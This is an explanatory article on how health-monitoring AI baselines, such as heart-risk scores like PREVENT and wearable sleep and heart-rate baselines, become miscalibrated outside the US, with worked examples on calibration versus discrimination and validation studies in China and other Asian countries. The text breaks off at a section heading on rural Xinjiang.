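# Health-monitoring AI and local ways of life: how baselines go wrong in non-Western populations and how they can be adapted

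## What is a baseline in health monitoring, and whose data set it?

Health-monitoring AI is software that uses measurements of a person's body or habits to assess their health, for example by estimating their probability of heart disease or warning that last night's readings were unusual. The measurements may come from a blood test, a wristwatch, a phone or whatever the person types in. To interpret a resting heart rate of 72 beats per minute, the software needs some idea of what heart rate to expect. The reference it compares a reading or a person with is called a baseline, and it can be a normal range, an expected value or an expected rate of disease.

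Developers calculate baselines from measurements they already have. These often come from people in a handful of countries, especially the United States, while the products are sold far more widely. For someone in Dhaka or Lima who eats, sleeps and works differently, the baseline may be mis-specified, meaning that it does not describe the people it is supposed to describe. Normal readings may then look abnormal, and abnormal readings may look normal.

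### Where the baseline enters three products

Heart-risk calculators are the oldest and simplest of these products. The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations use a patient's age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking, diabetes and current medication to estimate the probability of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. PREVENT is a risk model, meaning a formula or trained model that turns facts about a person into a probability of disease within a stated period. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the equations for a hypothetical woman and man whose risk factors matched the averages in a US national health survey. The woman's ten-year risk rose from 0.3% at age 30 to 17.4% at 79, and the man's from 0.7% to 22.8%. These expected disease rates are built into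 the formula, but the alarm threshold is set separately, in treatment guidelines. The 2025 US blood-pressure guidelines recommend starting medication at a predicted risk of 7.5%, which the average woman reaches at 68 and the average man at 63.

The Apple Watch's sleep score combines two kinds of baseline. It awards up to 50 points for how long the wearer slept, 30 for a consistent bedtime and 20 for few interruptions. Scoring duration requires an outside standard for how much sleep is enough. Apple (2025) based its scoring on guidance from three sleep organisations, and used more than five million nights of data from its own Heart and Movement Study to develop and test it. The duration standard is a population baseline, which developers estimate from a group of other people. For bedtime, the watch compares the latest night with the wearer's own last 13 nights. This is a personal baseline,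 estimated from one person's past readings. A waiter who falls asleep at two every morning should therefore lose few points for consistency, even though most people fall asleep earlier.

Personal baselines are now common in wearables. Google calculates a "personal range" for each health metric from up to 30 days of the user's data, and Garmin's *Health Status* (2026) describes a display that, after three weeks of wear, shows readings within the baseline in blue and those outside it in orange. A reading can be normal by a population baseline but abnormal by a personal one. A resting heart rate of 72 is unremarkable for an adult, but for a wearer who has averaged 58 all month it is high and may mean an infection. The manufacturer still decides part of the standard. Apple applies the same default rule to everybody, sending a notification when at least two overnight metrics leave the wearer's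 typical range.

Baselines are hardest to see in apps that log meals. The user types in or photographs a dish, and the app matches it to an entry in a food database, multiplies by the portion and adds the result to the day's total. The entry is an expected value, such as what a bowl of lentil soup usually contains. The daily energy target, which such apps typically calculate from age, sex, height, weight and activity, serves as a normal range, and a warning about too much salt or sugar requires an alarm threshold. If a household uses one more tablespoon of oil per bowl of lentils than the standard recipe, the log misses about 120 kilocalories a bowl, and the app bases its advice on the wrong total.

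### Ranking people and predicting how many fall ill

A risk model can fail in two separate ways, and the difference matters a good deal once a model leaves home.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will fall ill above those who will not. Suppose two of five patients go on to have a heart attack. That gives six pairs of one patient who had an attack and one who did not. If the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the attack in five of the six pairs, it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The usual measures, AUROC and the C-index, are versions of this fraction, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking.

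Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates of disease that follow. If a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 10%, about 100 of them should fall ill. If only 50 do, the model is poorly calibrated, but it may still rank people perfectly from lowest to highest risk, because doubling everyone's predicted risk doesn't change their order.

The ages that Krishnan and colleagues calculated illustrate how poor calibration would affect treatment. A woman with average risk factors reaches a predicted risk of 7.5% at age 68 and 15% at 77. If people with the same risk factors in another country developed heart disease at half the US rate, her true risk there would not reach 7.5% until about age 77, and a doctor who followed the calculator would offer her medication about nine years too early. If the disease were twice as common as in the US, the doctor would offer it years too late. Neither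 error would show up in a published C-index.

Good studies therefore report both measures. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found moderate-to-strong discrimination and calibration in a cohort representing 172.9 million people in the United States. External validation means testing a finished model on people from a different population than the one it was built on. Researchers choose how different that population is, and in this case PREVENT was also developed in the United States.

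### Whose data

The PREVENT equations are based on data from 3,281,919 people in 25 US datasets, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that about 3% of the participants were Asian, 5% Hispanic and 13% Black. It also cites a later test on more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, in which the equations performed slightly better for those two groups than for others. This is evidence in PREVENT's favour, but it concerns ethnicity, which is a poor stand-in for place. A Korean American in Los Angeles and an office worker in Seoul may share ancestry and still differ in diet, medical care and heart attack risk.

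Wearables seem to offer a way round the problem, because people all over the world already wear them. The most ambitious attempt so far is Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It is a foundation model, a large model first trained on unlabelled data and then adapted to many tasks with a small amount of labelled data. For the first stage, called pretraining, the researchers sampled ten weeks of data from each of five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users in more than 100 countries. The data included 34 measures for every minute, among them heart rate, steps, sleep stage and skin temperature. The researchers hid stretches of the record and trained the model to fill them in, which doesn't require anyone's diagnosis.

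Even this stage contains a population baseline. The researchers calculated one mean and one standard deviation for each signal across the whole pretraining set, then expressed every reading as a distance from that mean. Skin temperatures from a humid tropical city and a Nordic winter are therefore compared with the same mean, and countries that supplied more wearers had more influence on it.

The health labels are another matter. They came from 13,985 people, about one for every 360 in the pretraining set, who had taken part in three prospective studies:

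- 1,655 adults in a study of metabolic, heart and respiratory health, who gave blood at a commercial laboratory and reported their medical history;
- 6,377 in a sleep study, which Google designed partly to improve the Fitbit Sleep Score;
- 5,953 in a study of mental health and phone use.

All of them lived in the United States. About 79% were white, compared with 58% in the census figures the researchers provide, and 582 were Asian. They were also heavier than the worldwide group: 43% had a body-mass index of 30 or more, compared with 28% in pretraining. The numbers for single diseases are very small. Of the 1,524 people covered by the cardiovascular diagnosis label, 2.3%, or about 35, reported a diagnosis. Some labels also depend on an older baseline. SensorFM's 35 test tasks include predicting a person's Framingham risk score, so its predictions are judged against the output of another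 formula, which is named after a town in Massachusetts.

Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that both groups reflect the kind of people who buy these devices and may not represent the US or global population, and they call for targeted recruitment and separate tests by subgroup. Their main result is still impressive, with a simple formula on top of SensorFM beating models built on hand-designed features in 34 of the 35 tasks. This shows generality across health conditions, but there is no evidence in the 35 tasks about generality across countries, because every answer used to check the results came from a US resident.

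Even the pretraining data for Apple's behavioural model came from a study open only to US residents. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 161,855 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which also supplied the nights of data used for Apple's sleep score. Participants owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. About 79% described themselves as white and 36% were women. The researchers wrote that the dataset was, to their knowledge, the largest and most diverse of its kind, but warned that it does not fully represent the US population.

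Watches come off and batteries die, so the weekly records used in that model have gaps. The researchers filled each gap with the average for all participants and added a flag to mark the value as missing. The model did worse when they used the person's own average instead, and they think this may be because individual averages were too noisy. A missing hour is therefore filled with the value for an average American Apple Watch owner. The flag lets the model give that value less weight, but a US cohort cannot show whether the adjustment is large enough for someone whose ordinary days are far from that average.

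Samsung's HiMAE draws on a wider population than Apple's model. In *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on roughly 80,000 hours of pulse signals from 47,644 people in the USA, Brazil, Bangladesh and South Korea. Most wearable research passes over the last three countries or treats them separately. However, the researchers had no demographic details for individual participants, so they could not check whether the model works as well for, say, older Bangladeshi women as for young Korean men. The labels again came from elsewhere. For blood tests, the researchers used watch data and laboratory results from Tulane University in New Orleans, and counted results in the bottom quarter of values as negative and those in the top quarter as positive. In that task, "abnormal" means high compared with other results, which is not necessarily unhealthy.

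### Why unlabelled data do not supply local disease rates

Researchers pretrained SensorFM on data from five million people in 100 countries, which taught it to describe a person's day as a list of numbers. To predict a condition such as diabetes, they then freeze the model and fit a simple formula that links those numbers to labels from a group of people whose condition is recorded. Health outcomes enter only at this second stage, so the system's information about how often a disease accompanies a given pattern comes from the labelled group.

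Suppose wrist sensors in two countries record the same pattern of little walking and short nights. Among people with that pattern, 10 in 100 have diabetes in the first country and 20 in 100 in the second, where diets differ and fewer people get tested early. A formula fitted in the first country will return 10% in both. Another million weeks of sensor data from the second country would not change that without blood tests to show who has diabetes. This is one form of what researchers call distribution shift, any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

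The argument has limits. Some conditions, such as an irregular heartbeat, show up in the signal itself, and if they look the same everywhere, a formula fitted in Ohio may work well in Dhaka. Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many daily routines may also make a model less sensitive to variation unrelated to health. They found that SensorFM needed fewer labelled examples than models built on hand-designed features, although with very few labels, age and other demographic facts were already strong predictors for many tasks. If SensorFM also needed fewer labels abroad, a country could get a usable local model from a modest study instead of a huge one. This seems to me the best case for global pretraining, but it still depends on collecting some local labels, and the experiment behind it used American ones.

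Labels are scarce because diagnoses, laboratory results and proper questionnaires cost money, take time and are nearly impossible to collect after the fact, as Liu and McDuff (2026) point out in *SensorFM*. Studies that can pay for them cluster in a few places. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered trials of AI in healthcare, of which 33% are in Western Europe, 27% in North America and 21% in East Asia, mostly China. Africa has 2.2%, South America 1.5% and South Asia 1.0%, or about 85 trials for a region that includes India's 1.4 billion people. Trials are not training sets, but researchers probably record outcomes in much the same places.

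### What "non-Western" can mean

That map also shows how imprecise the term "non-Western" is. It groups China, which has a large and growing share of trials, with South Asia, which has hardly any. It covers most of humanity, and those people share no single diet, working day or pattern of disease. The term is almost no use for describing how people live, but it is somewhat useful for describing data, because it identifies populations that, with exceptions such as China, have supplied few of the labelled records behind current baselines.

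Habits can differ as much within a country as between countries. A programmer in Bengaluru who works California hours may sleep more like a night nurse in Leeds than like a farmer two hours' drive away. Western populations are no more uniform, and the Fitbit owners who supplied SensorFM's labels are a particular subset even of the US population. The relevant group therefore depends on the baseline. For a bedtime norm, it may be people who work nights, wherever they live. For a heart-risk model, it is people among whom the same risk factors lead to disease at the same rate, and national borders are only a first guess at who belongs to that group.

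## How can a model that is right in one population be wrong in another?

Many risk models add up a person's risk factors, each with its own weight. In a logistic regression, which is a common form, the sum looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of disease and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. Each X is a fact about the person, such as age or smoking, and each β is the weight of that fact. The intercept, α, sets the general level of risk.

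Only the Xs come from the patient. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an estimate also depends on the average risk in a population and the relative risk that goes with each factor, and that developers often fix both when they build the model. A calculator built this way gives the same answer for the same facts in Ohio and in Dhaka. That answer can be wrong in Dhaka in five ways, which call for different evidence and repairs.

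### 1. The mix of people differs

The new population may have more old people or more smokers, while people with the same profile run the same risk in both populations. In symbols, P(X), the distribution of profiles, changes, but P(Y | X), the probability of disease given a profile, does not. Profiles can differ widely even between groups within one country. *Tobacco smoking and risks of >470 diseases in China* reports that 67.7% of the men and 3.2% of the women in the China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of more than 512,000 adults, had ever smoked regularly.

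This is the mildest of the five problems. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated after such a change, provided every profile in the new population was also present in the old one. Discrimination can still change. Among the Chinese women, for example, smoking hardly helps to rank them because nearly all give the same answer.

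But every real model has flaws, and a small flaw can cause a larger average error in a population with a different mix of people. Suppose a model overstates smokers' risk by 5 percentage points and is right for everyone else. Its average error would be 0.16 points among the women in the Biobank and 3.4 points among the men, because far more of the men smoke.

### 2. The disease is more or less common at every risk profile

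When only α is wrong, people with identical profiles have different risks in the two places, and the odds differ by the same factor for all of them. *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charets* (Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues, 2019) describes revised charts that come close to this pattern. In these charts, a 60-year-old man who smokes, has no diabetes, and has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a total cholesterol of 5 mmol/L has a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. His odds are therefore about three and a half times as high in central Asia. The researchers calculated these figures by adjusting one set of models to regional estimates of disease incidence, rather than by following such men in each region, so the contrast is only as accurate as those estimates.

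The intercept absorbs the average effect of everything the model leaves out, including diet, air quality and medical treatment, so it partly reflects local habits. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which investigators looked for the cause of poor calibration. In one, an American heart-risk model developed on decades-old data overestimated risk in a more recent American cohort, and the investigators suggested that differences in salt and trans fat intake might explain the error. If so, a baseline can go out of date even in the country where it was developed, because people change what they eat.

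### 3. A risk factor has a different effect

Here one of the β weights is wrong. Chen, Peto and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting male and female trends in tobacco-attributed mortality in China*, compared death rates in smokers and men who had never smoked. Smokers died at 1.22 times the rate of never-smokers in rural areas and at 1.65 times the rate in cities. For urban men who had started before age 20, the ratio was 1.98. All these smokers would tick the same box on a form, but those in cities were more likely to have smoked cigarettes throughout their adult lives, while rural men were more likely to have used other kinds of tobacco. *Dose–response relationship between active smoking and lung cancer mortality/prevalence* points to heavy exposure to cooking-oil fumes and household coal smoke as another possible reason. If those raise the risk of non-smokers too, the ratio between smokers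 and non-smokers shrinks.

Diabetes is an example in the other direction. It almost doubles the death rate in high-income countries, but in Mexico City a previous diagnosis quadrupled it (Herrington, Alegre-Díaz and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of diabetes duration and glycaemic control on 14-year cause-specific mortality*). Treatment is probably part of the reason. Half of the diagnosed participants had poor control of their blood glucose, with an HbA1c (a measure of its average level) above 9%. A model that takes its diabetes weight from a high-income country would understate the risk of a Mexican woman with diabetes, though it might be about right for her neighbour without it. Raising α would improve the first estimate but make the neighbour's too high.

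How often this happens is open to argument. Kaptoge and colleagues studied 376,177 people in 85 cohorts and found no evidence that the relative effects of risk factors on heart disease and stroke differed by region. However, 66% of those people lived in Europe and 23% in North America, with most of the rest in Japan and Australia, so the study hardly tested the regions where a difference would matter most. The Chinese and Mexican ratios above are weak evidence against the finding because they cover deaths from all causes. *Association of Hypertension and Diabetes with Ischemic Heart Disease and Stroke Mortality* provides more relevant figures. People with diabetes died of ischaemic heart disease at about 2 times the rate of people without it in India, 2.4 times in China and 3.7 times in Mexico, compared with 2.2 times for all cardiovascular deaths in high-income countries. Only Mexico's ratio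 is well above the high-income figure. For heart disease, it seems reasonable to assume that relative effects carry over unless there is a specific reason for doubt, such as poor diabetes care.

### 4. The same reading means something else

Some readings are only stand-ins for what the developers want to know. A phone cannot measure mood, but it can count how often its owner leaves the house. The reasoning behind such an app runs along a chain:

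low mood → few outings → little movement in the phone's location record

The app works backwards from the record to the mood. In a household where three generations live together and relatives visit every evening, a second chain leads to the same record:

ordinary family life → few outings → little movement in the phone's location record

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of people in each of two places have low mood. Where the developers collected their data, 60% of people with low mood go out fewer than four times a week, as do 15% of everyone else. Someone who goes out that rarely has a 31% chance of low mood. In the second place, the share is still 60% among people with low mood but 50% among everyone else, so the same reading corresponds to a 12% chance. The app is also worse at ranking people there by how likely they are to have low mood.

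A recorded family history predicted prostate cancer more strongly in ordinary clinical records than in one screening trial. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, investigators believed this was because the trial's researchers recorded family history for every participant, while doctors in ordinary clinics might note it only when a relative had an aggressive cancer.

Answering "no" to a calculator's question about diabetes can also mean different things in different populations. Herrington and colleagues tested the blood of their participants in Mexico City and found that 28% of those with diabetes had not been diagnosed. These people would all have answered "no", yet they died of vascular, kidney or infectious disease at three times the rate of people without diabetes.

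In the data, a difference in how clinics record a risk factor is hard to distinguish from a difference in the factor's effect, because the model's weight (β) for that factor is wrong in both cases. But the fixes may be quite different. If smoking really is less deadly among older rural men, the model needs a new weight. If clinics record family history only when it is striking, staff could start asking every patient about it and leave the weight unchanged.

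### 5. The label or the alarm threshold came from other people

A model learns to predict a label that people have defined, and their definitions can differ. In another case that Swaminathan and colleagues collected, a model of seven-year cardiometabolic risk overestimated disease in an Australian study, partly because the two research teams had defined cardiovascular disease differently. The definition can also depend on who is in the sample. Samsung's researchers counted the top quarter of blood-test results from New Orleans as positive. In a population with generally higher values, far more than a quarter could exceed the same cut-off.

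The threshold for action can also be wrong, even when every predicted probability is right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that treating people from a risk of 10% upwards means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In general, a threshold of t values the harm of one unnecessary treatment at t / (1 − t) of the benefit of a necessary one. When clinicians from different countries discussed advanced surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. If an alarm sends a patient on a day's journey to the nearest cardiologist, a false alarm does more harm than it does in a city with a clinic nearby, so the threshold should probably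 be higher.

### Sensor error needs a different repair

The readings themselves may also be inaccurate. Most watches estimate pulse by shining light into the skin to detect changes in blood volume, and melanin, which darkens skin, absorbs and scatters some of that light. A 2026 review by Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies Assessing the Validity…*, covered 186 studies that compared consumer wearables with a reference device. Only 35 reported skin tone on the standard Fitzpatrick scale, and the median share of participants with the two darkest skin types was 0%. The size of the error in users with those skin types therefore remains largely unknown.

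Comparing a watch with a chest strap can show whether a false alarm comes from the sensor or the baseline. If the watch shows 72 beats per minute and the strap shows 66, engineers need to improve the watch's optics or signal processing. If both show 72 and the app still raises a false alarm, they need to correct the baseline instead.

The distinction also matters because adjusting a model for a whole country can hide a sensor error that still needs fixing. Suppose a watch reads too high on dark skin, and the company responds by lowering every predicted risk in Nigeria. The national average may then look right, but estimates would be too low for lighter-skinned Nigerians and still too high for dark-skinned users in France.

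### Measuring the error in predicted risks

The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = number of people who fall ill / sum of everyone's predicted risks

In the earlier example, 1,000 people have a predicted risk of 10% but only 50 fall ill, so O/E is 50/100, or 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk.

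Two further measures come from a small second regression, which Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, set out. Researchers take each person's predicted log-odds, the right-hand side of the first formula, and call it the linear predictor, or LP. They then fit this equation to what happened in the new population, with q as the actual probability of disease:

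log(q / (1 − q)) = γ + S × LP

- The calibration slope is S, and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Above 1, they are too close together.
- Calibration-in-the-large is the value of γ when researchers fix S at 1. Its ideal value is 0. A negative value means overestimation and a positive one means underestimation.

A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The O/E was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72, and the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%. A wrong α mainly affects calibration-in-the-large. Wrong weights often affect the slope, although errors in several weights can partly cancel out.

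### When the true odds are half the predicted odds

Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted ten-year risk is 10% or more, using a model that is perfectly calibrated in its home population of 2,000 people. In a second population, the true odds are half the predicted odds for every risk profile, and in a third they are double. The table compares all three, with 1,850 healthy people in each to keep the arithmetic simple.

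| Predicted risk | Stay healthy, in each population | Fall ill at home | Fall ill, odds halved | True risk, odds halved | Fall ill, odds doubled | True risk, odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 20 | 10 | 1.0% | 40 | 3.9% |
| 8% | 460 | 40 | 20 | 4.2% | 80 | 14.8% |
| 15% | 340 | 60 | 30 | 8.1% | 120 | 26.1% |
| 30% | 70 | 30 | 15 | 17.6% | 60 | 46.2% |

When the true odds are half the predicted odds, a predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1/9, corresponds to true odds of 1/18, which is a risk of 1/19, or 5.3%. A true risk of 10% corresponds to predicted odds of 2/9, which is a predicted risk of 2/11, or 18.2%. Doctors who intend to treat people with a true risk of at least 10% should therefore treat only those with a predicted risk of at least 18.2%. If they use a predicted risk of 10% as the cut-off, they needlessly treat everyone between 10% and 18.2%.

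In the table, that means the 370 people with a predicted risk of 15%. Thirty of them will fall ill, but their true risk of 8.1% is below the level at which the doctors meant to act. The model predicts 139.2 cases and 75 occur, so the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) is 0.54. Calibration-in-the-large is log(0.5), or −0.69, and the slope is 1. Once someone has measured the local disease rate, correcting the predictions takes only simple arithmetic.

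The error leaves the population very slightly worse off than if the doctors had treated nobody. They treat 455 people, of whom 45 would have fallen ill and 410 would not. At a rate of nine unnecessary treatments cancelling out one necessary one, the 410 cancel out 45.6 necessary treatments, slightly more than the 45 given. With the correct cut-off, the doctors would treat 15 people who need it and 70 who don't, for a net gain equal to about 7 necessary treatments. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the general pattern, in which systematic overestimation can make a model worse than treating nobody and systematic underestimation can make it worse than treating everybody.

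When the true odds are twice the predicted odds, the model misses patients who should be treated. A predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 18.2%, and the correct cut-off is a predicted risk of 5.3%. The 540 people with a predicted risk of 8% have a true risk of 14.8%, but they get no treatment, and 80 of them fall ill. O/E is 1.75 and calibration-in-the-large is +0.69.

### Why the AUROC does not change

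The AUROC is 0.75 in all three populations. Halving the odds removes half of the ill people from every row of the table. That halves both the number of pairs of one ill and one healthy person and the number of those pairs that the model orders correctly, so the fraction ordered correctly stays the same. This is a case of a theorem in van Amsterdam's paper. The theorem holds whenever the disease becomes more or less common but the ill and the healthy each keep their own mix of profiles.

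Reporting only the AUROC therefore does not show whether a model has this fault, even when the error is much larger. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

In practice, too, models with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in calibration. The case study in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested popular techniques that rebalance the training data when a disease is rare. The average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without them, but calibration-in-the-large fell from about 0.06 to as low as −1.50, at which the true odds were less than a quarter of the predicted odds. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two heart-risk scores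 in about two million UK patients. At a threshold of 20%, the score with an AUROC of 0.771 would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The other, with an AUROC of 0.776, overestimated risk and would select 206.

More testing in the population a model was fitted to won't show whether it is wrong in another, because the model will match the first population's average disease rate more or less automatically. The developer needs outcomes from another population and a measure of calibration. Many developers never report calibration. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, it is the measure that studies of machine-learning models in medicine most often leave out, sometimes even when they claim external validation.

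A different mix of people is enough to change a model's AUROC, so a change in AUROC is not reliable evidence of a fault either. Van Amsterdam tested this idea on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. He expected the mix to affect AUROC in models that predict future disease, and changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much in those models as in models that diagnose a present condition. This result agrees with the theory, but the support is thin because only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

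### Which faults can be detected without local disease outcomes?

Collecting outcomes takes years, so it would be useful to know in advance whether a model will fail. Some of the faults show signs in data that a company or health service already has or could get within weeks.

| What differs | What can be checked before outcomes arrive |
|---|---|
| Mix of people | Local ages, habits and readings, compared with those in the development data |
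| Disease frequency at every profile | Published regional disease rates, as a rough guide |
| Effect of a risk factor | Background details that raise suspicion, such as the age at which smokers started |
| Meaning of a reading | Interviews about why people behave as they do, or a reference test in a small sample |
| Label or threshold | The written definition of the disease, and local views on the cost of a false alarm |

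The first of these checks, comparing incoming readings with the training data, is easy to automate but unreliable as a general safety test. In the worked example, when the true odds halve, the share of people with a predicted risk above 10% only moves from 25% to 24%. Software running this check would find almost nothing, while doctors treated 370 people needlessly. The same software would flag the large difference in smoking between the Chinese men and women, even if the model were right for both.

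Published disease rates are more informative, but a rate reflects the mix of people as well as the risk for people with a given profile. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed in patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration-in-the-large of −1.04, even though the two rates alone would lead one to expect an underestimate.

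Van Amsterdam points out that if a place changes the risk itself, and not only the mix of people who live there, data from other places cannot establish how well the model will work, so somebody has to record who falls ill in that place. Snell and colleagues found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 people who develop the disease and 200 who do not. In the population with halved odds, where 75 people in 1,925 fall ill, that would mean following more than 5,000 people for ten years.

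## How far off are heart-risk scores outside the populations they came from?

Researchers have tested heart-risk scores many times by following thousands of people for ten years. Most of the evidence concerns five groups of scores. *Cardiovascular risk assessment tools in Asia* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind several of them.

- The Framingham scores come from a mostly white sample in Framingham, Massachusetts. An early version predicts only coronary heart disease, which includes heart attacks. A later, general version, based on 8,491 people, adds stroke, heart failure and narrowed arteries in the limbs.
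- The Pooled Cohort Equations, or PCE, appeared in the United States in 2013. They use data from 24,626 people and predict heart attack and stroke.
- SCORE predicts only cardiovascular deaths and uses data from 205,178 Europeans. Its successor, SCORE2, now has a version adjusted for Asia-Pacific countries.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) charts, described earlier, come in separate versions for 21 regions of the world.
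- PREVENT is the newest American score and, unlike the PCE, does not use race.

*The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a critical commentary on the American guideline of that name, warns that risk percentages from the PREVENT and SCORE2 scores are not interchangeable, because the scores are based on different populations, cover different ages and count different outcomes.

### Western scores in four Asian countries

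Nomali, Khalili and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia*, combined 21 tests of six scores from 16 studies. All the studies took place in China, Japan, South Korea or Iran, so they don't cover India, Indonesia or most other Asian countries.

The scores ranked people fairly well. Depending on the score and the sex, the average C-index was between 0.72 and 0.79. The predicted risks were much less reliable:

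- The coronary Framingham score had a ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) of 0.21 in men and 0.28 in women. It predicted roughly four to five times as many cases as occurred.
- The PCE underestimated risk, with an O/E of 1.11 in men and 1.81 in women. They predicted only about 55% of the women's cases.
- The general Framingham score and SCORE predicted too many cases in men and too few in women. SCORE's errors were small, with an O/E of 0.98 in men and 1.09 in women when the reviewers assumed that its true performance was the same everywhere.

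These averages are uncertain. Only two studies tested the coronary Framingham score, and its confidence interval for men runs from 0.018 to 2.49. The published interval for women, 0.33 to 2.33, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.28, so one of those figures must be a misprint. The reviewers calculated that the O/E in a new study of the PCE in women could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 15.74. They also judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the original researchers had dropped people with missing data.

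The individual results for the PCE show why the range is so wide. The table gives the number of cases the PCE predicted for every 100 that occurred. The figures for Yinzhou and rural northern China come from Nomali and colleagues. The others come from *External validation of three atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk equations in rural areas* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which tested the PCE in Xinjiang and collected earlier results from elsewhere.

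| Where | Predicted per 100 cases in men | Predicted per 100 cases in women |
|---|---|---|
| Rural northern China | 167 | 153 |
| Yinzhou, eastern China | 163 | 66 |
| South Korea | 157 | 72 |
| New Zealand | about 140 | about 160 |
| Austria | 73 | 54 |
| Rural Xinjiang, north-western China | 51 | 30 |

No single "Asian" correction could fix these errors. Cutting every prediction by 40% would make the predictions more accurate for men in Yinzhou, but would put those for men in Xinjiang at less than a third of their true risk. The errors also occur outside Asia. In Austria the PCE missed almost half of the women's cases, and in New Zealand they predicted far too many cases for both sexes. A badly calibrated score is therefore not enough by itself to show that people live in a non-Western way.

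Nomali and colleagues list an even more extreme result from Fangshan, a rural part of Beijing, where the PCE supposedly predicted only 12 cases for every 100 that occurred among women. This is hard to believe because, according to Jiang and colleagues, a Chinese score overestimated women's risk by 29% in the same cohort. The Chinese score would have to predict about eleven times as many cases as the PCE, whereas in Xinjiang the two scores differed by a factor of about 2.6.

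### One chart for ten regions of China

The WHO charts are meant to account for regional differences, but they treat all of China as part of one region, East Asia. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, tested the East Asian model in the China Kadoorie Biobank, which recruited adults in five urban and five rural areas between 2004 and 2008. They analysed the 412,225 participants aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart disease or stroke, and followed them for a median of 11 years. The version they tested needs no blood sample because it uses only age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure and body-mass index.

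The model underestimated risk in eight of the ten areas. The exceptions were Wuzhong and Tongxiang, both in the prosperous east, near Shanghai. Over ten years, more than 30% of men and women in Nangang, a district of the northern city of Harbin, had a stroke, compared with fewer than 10% in Wuzhong. The model was also worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk women in Nangang (C-index 0.642) than in Wuzhong (0.763).

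Yang and colleagues then recalibrated the model for each area using local disease rates. Across the whole cohort, the number of predicted cases rose from 19% to 103% of the observed number in women, and from 54% to 109% in men. This improvement is probably larger than recalibration would achieve in a Chinese clinic. The starting figures seem to come from the WHO model before it was adjusted for East Asia, whereas a clinic would use the adjusted version. The researchers also tested the recalibration on the same people they used to calculate it, which makes good calibration almost inevitable. They acknowledge that each recalibrated version is a new model and needs testing on other people.

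Recalibration also raised the overall C-index, by 0.075 to 0.749 for women and by 0.055 to 0.753 for men, mainly because the adjustment differed between areas. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change their order, and within each area the order stayed almost the same. The largest improvement in any area's C-index was from 0.740 to 0.747. Under the East Asian model, two men with identical risk factors have the same predicted risk even if one lives in Harbin and the other in Wuzhong. After recalibration, the man in Harbin correctly has the higher risk. Yang and colleagues point out that this amounts to adding a person's area to the list of predictors.

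The recalibrated model still slightly underestimated risk in people with diabetes. This version doesn't include diabetes as an input, so people with and without diabetes get the same predicted risk if their other inputs match.

It is also unclear how local a model should be. The ten areas are single districts and counties, and Yang and colleagues accept that recalibrating for every such place in China isn't feasible. They suggest starting with larger areas, such as provinces.

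### Women in rural Xinjiang

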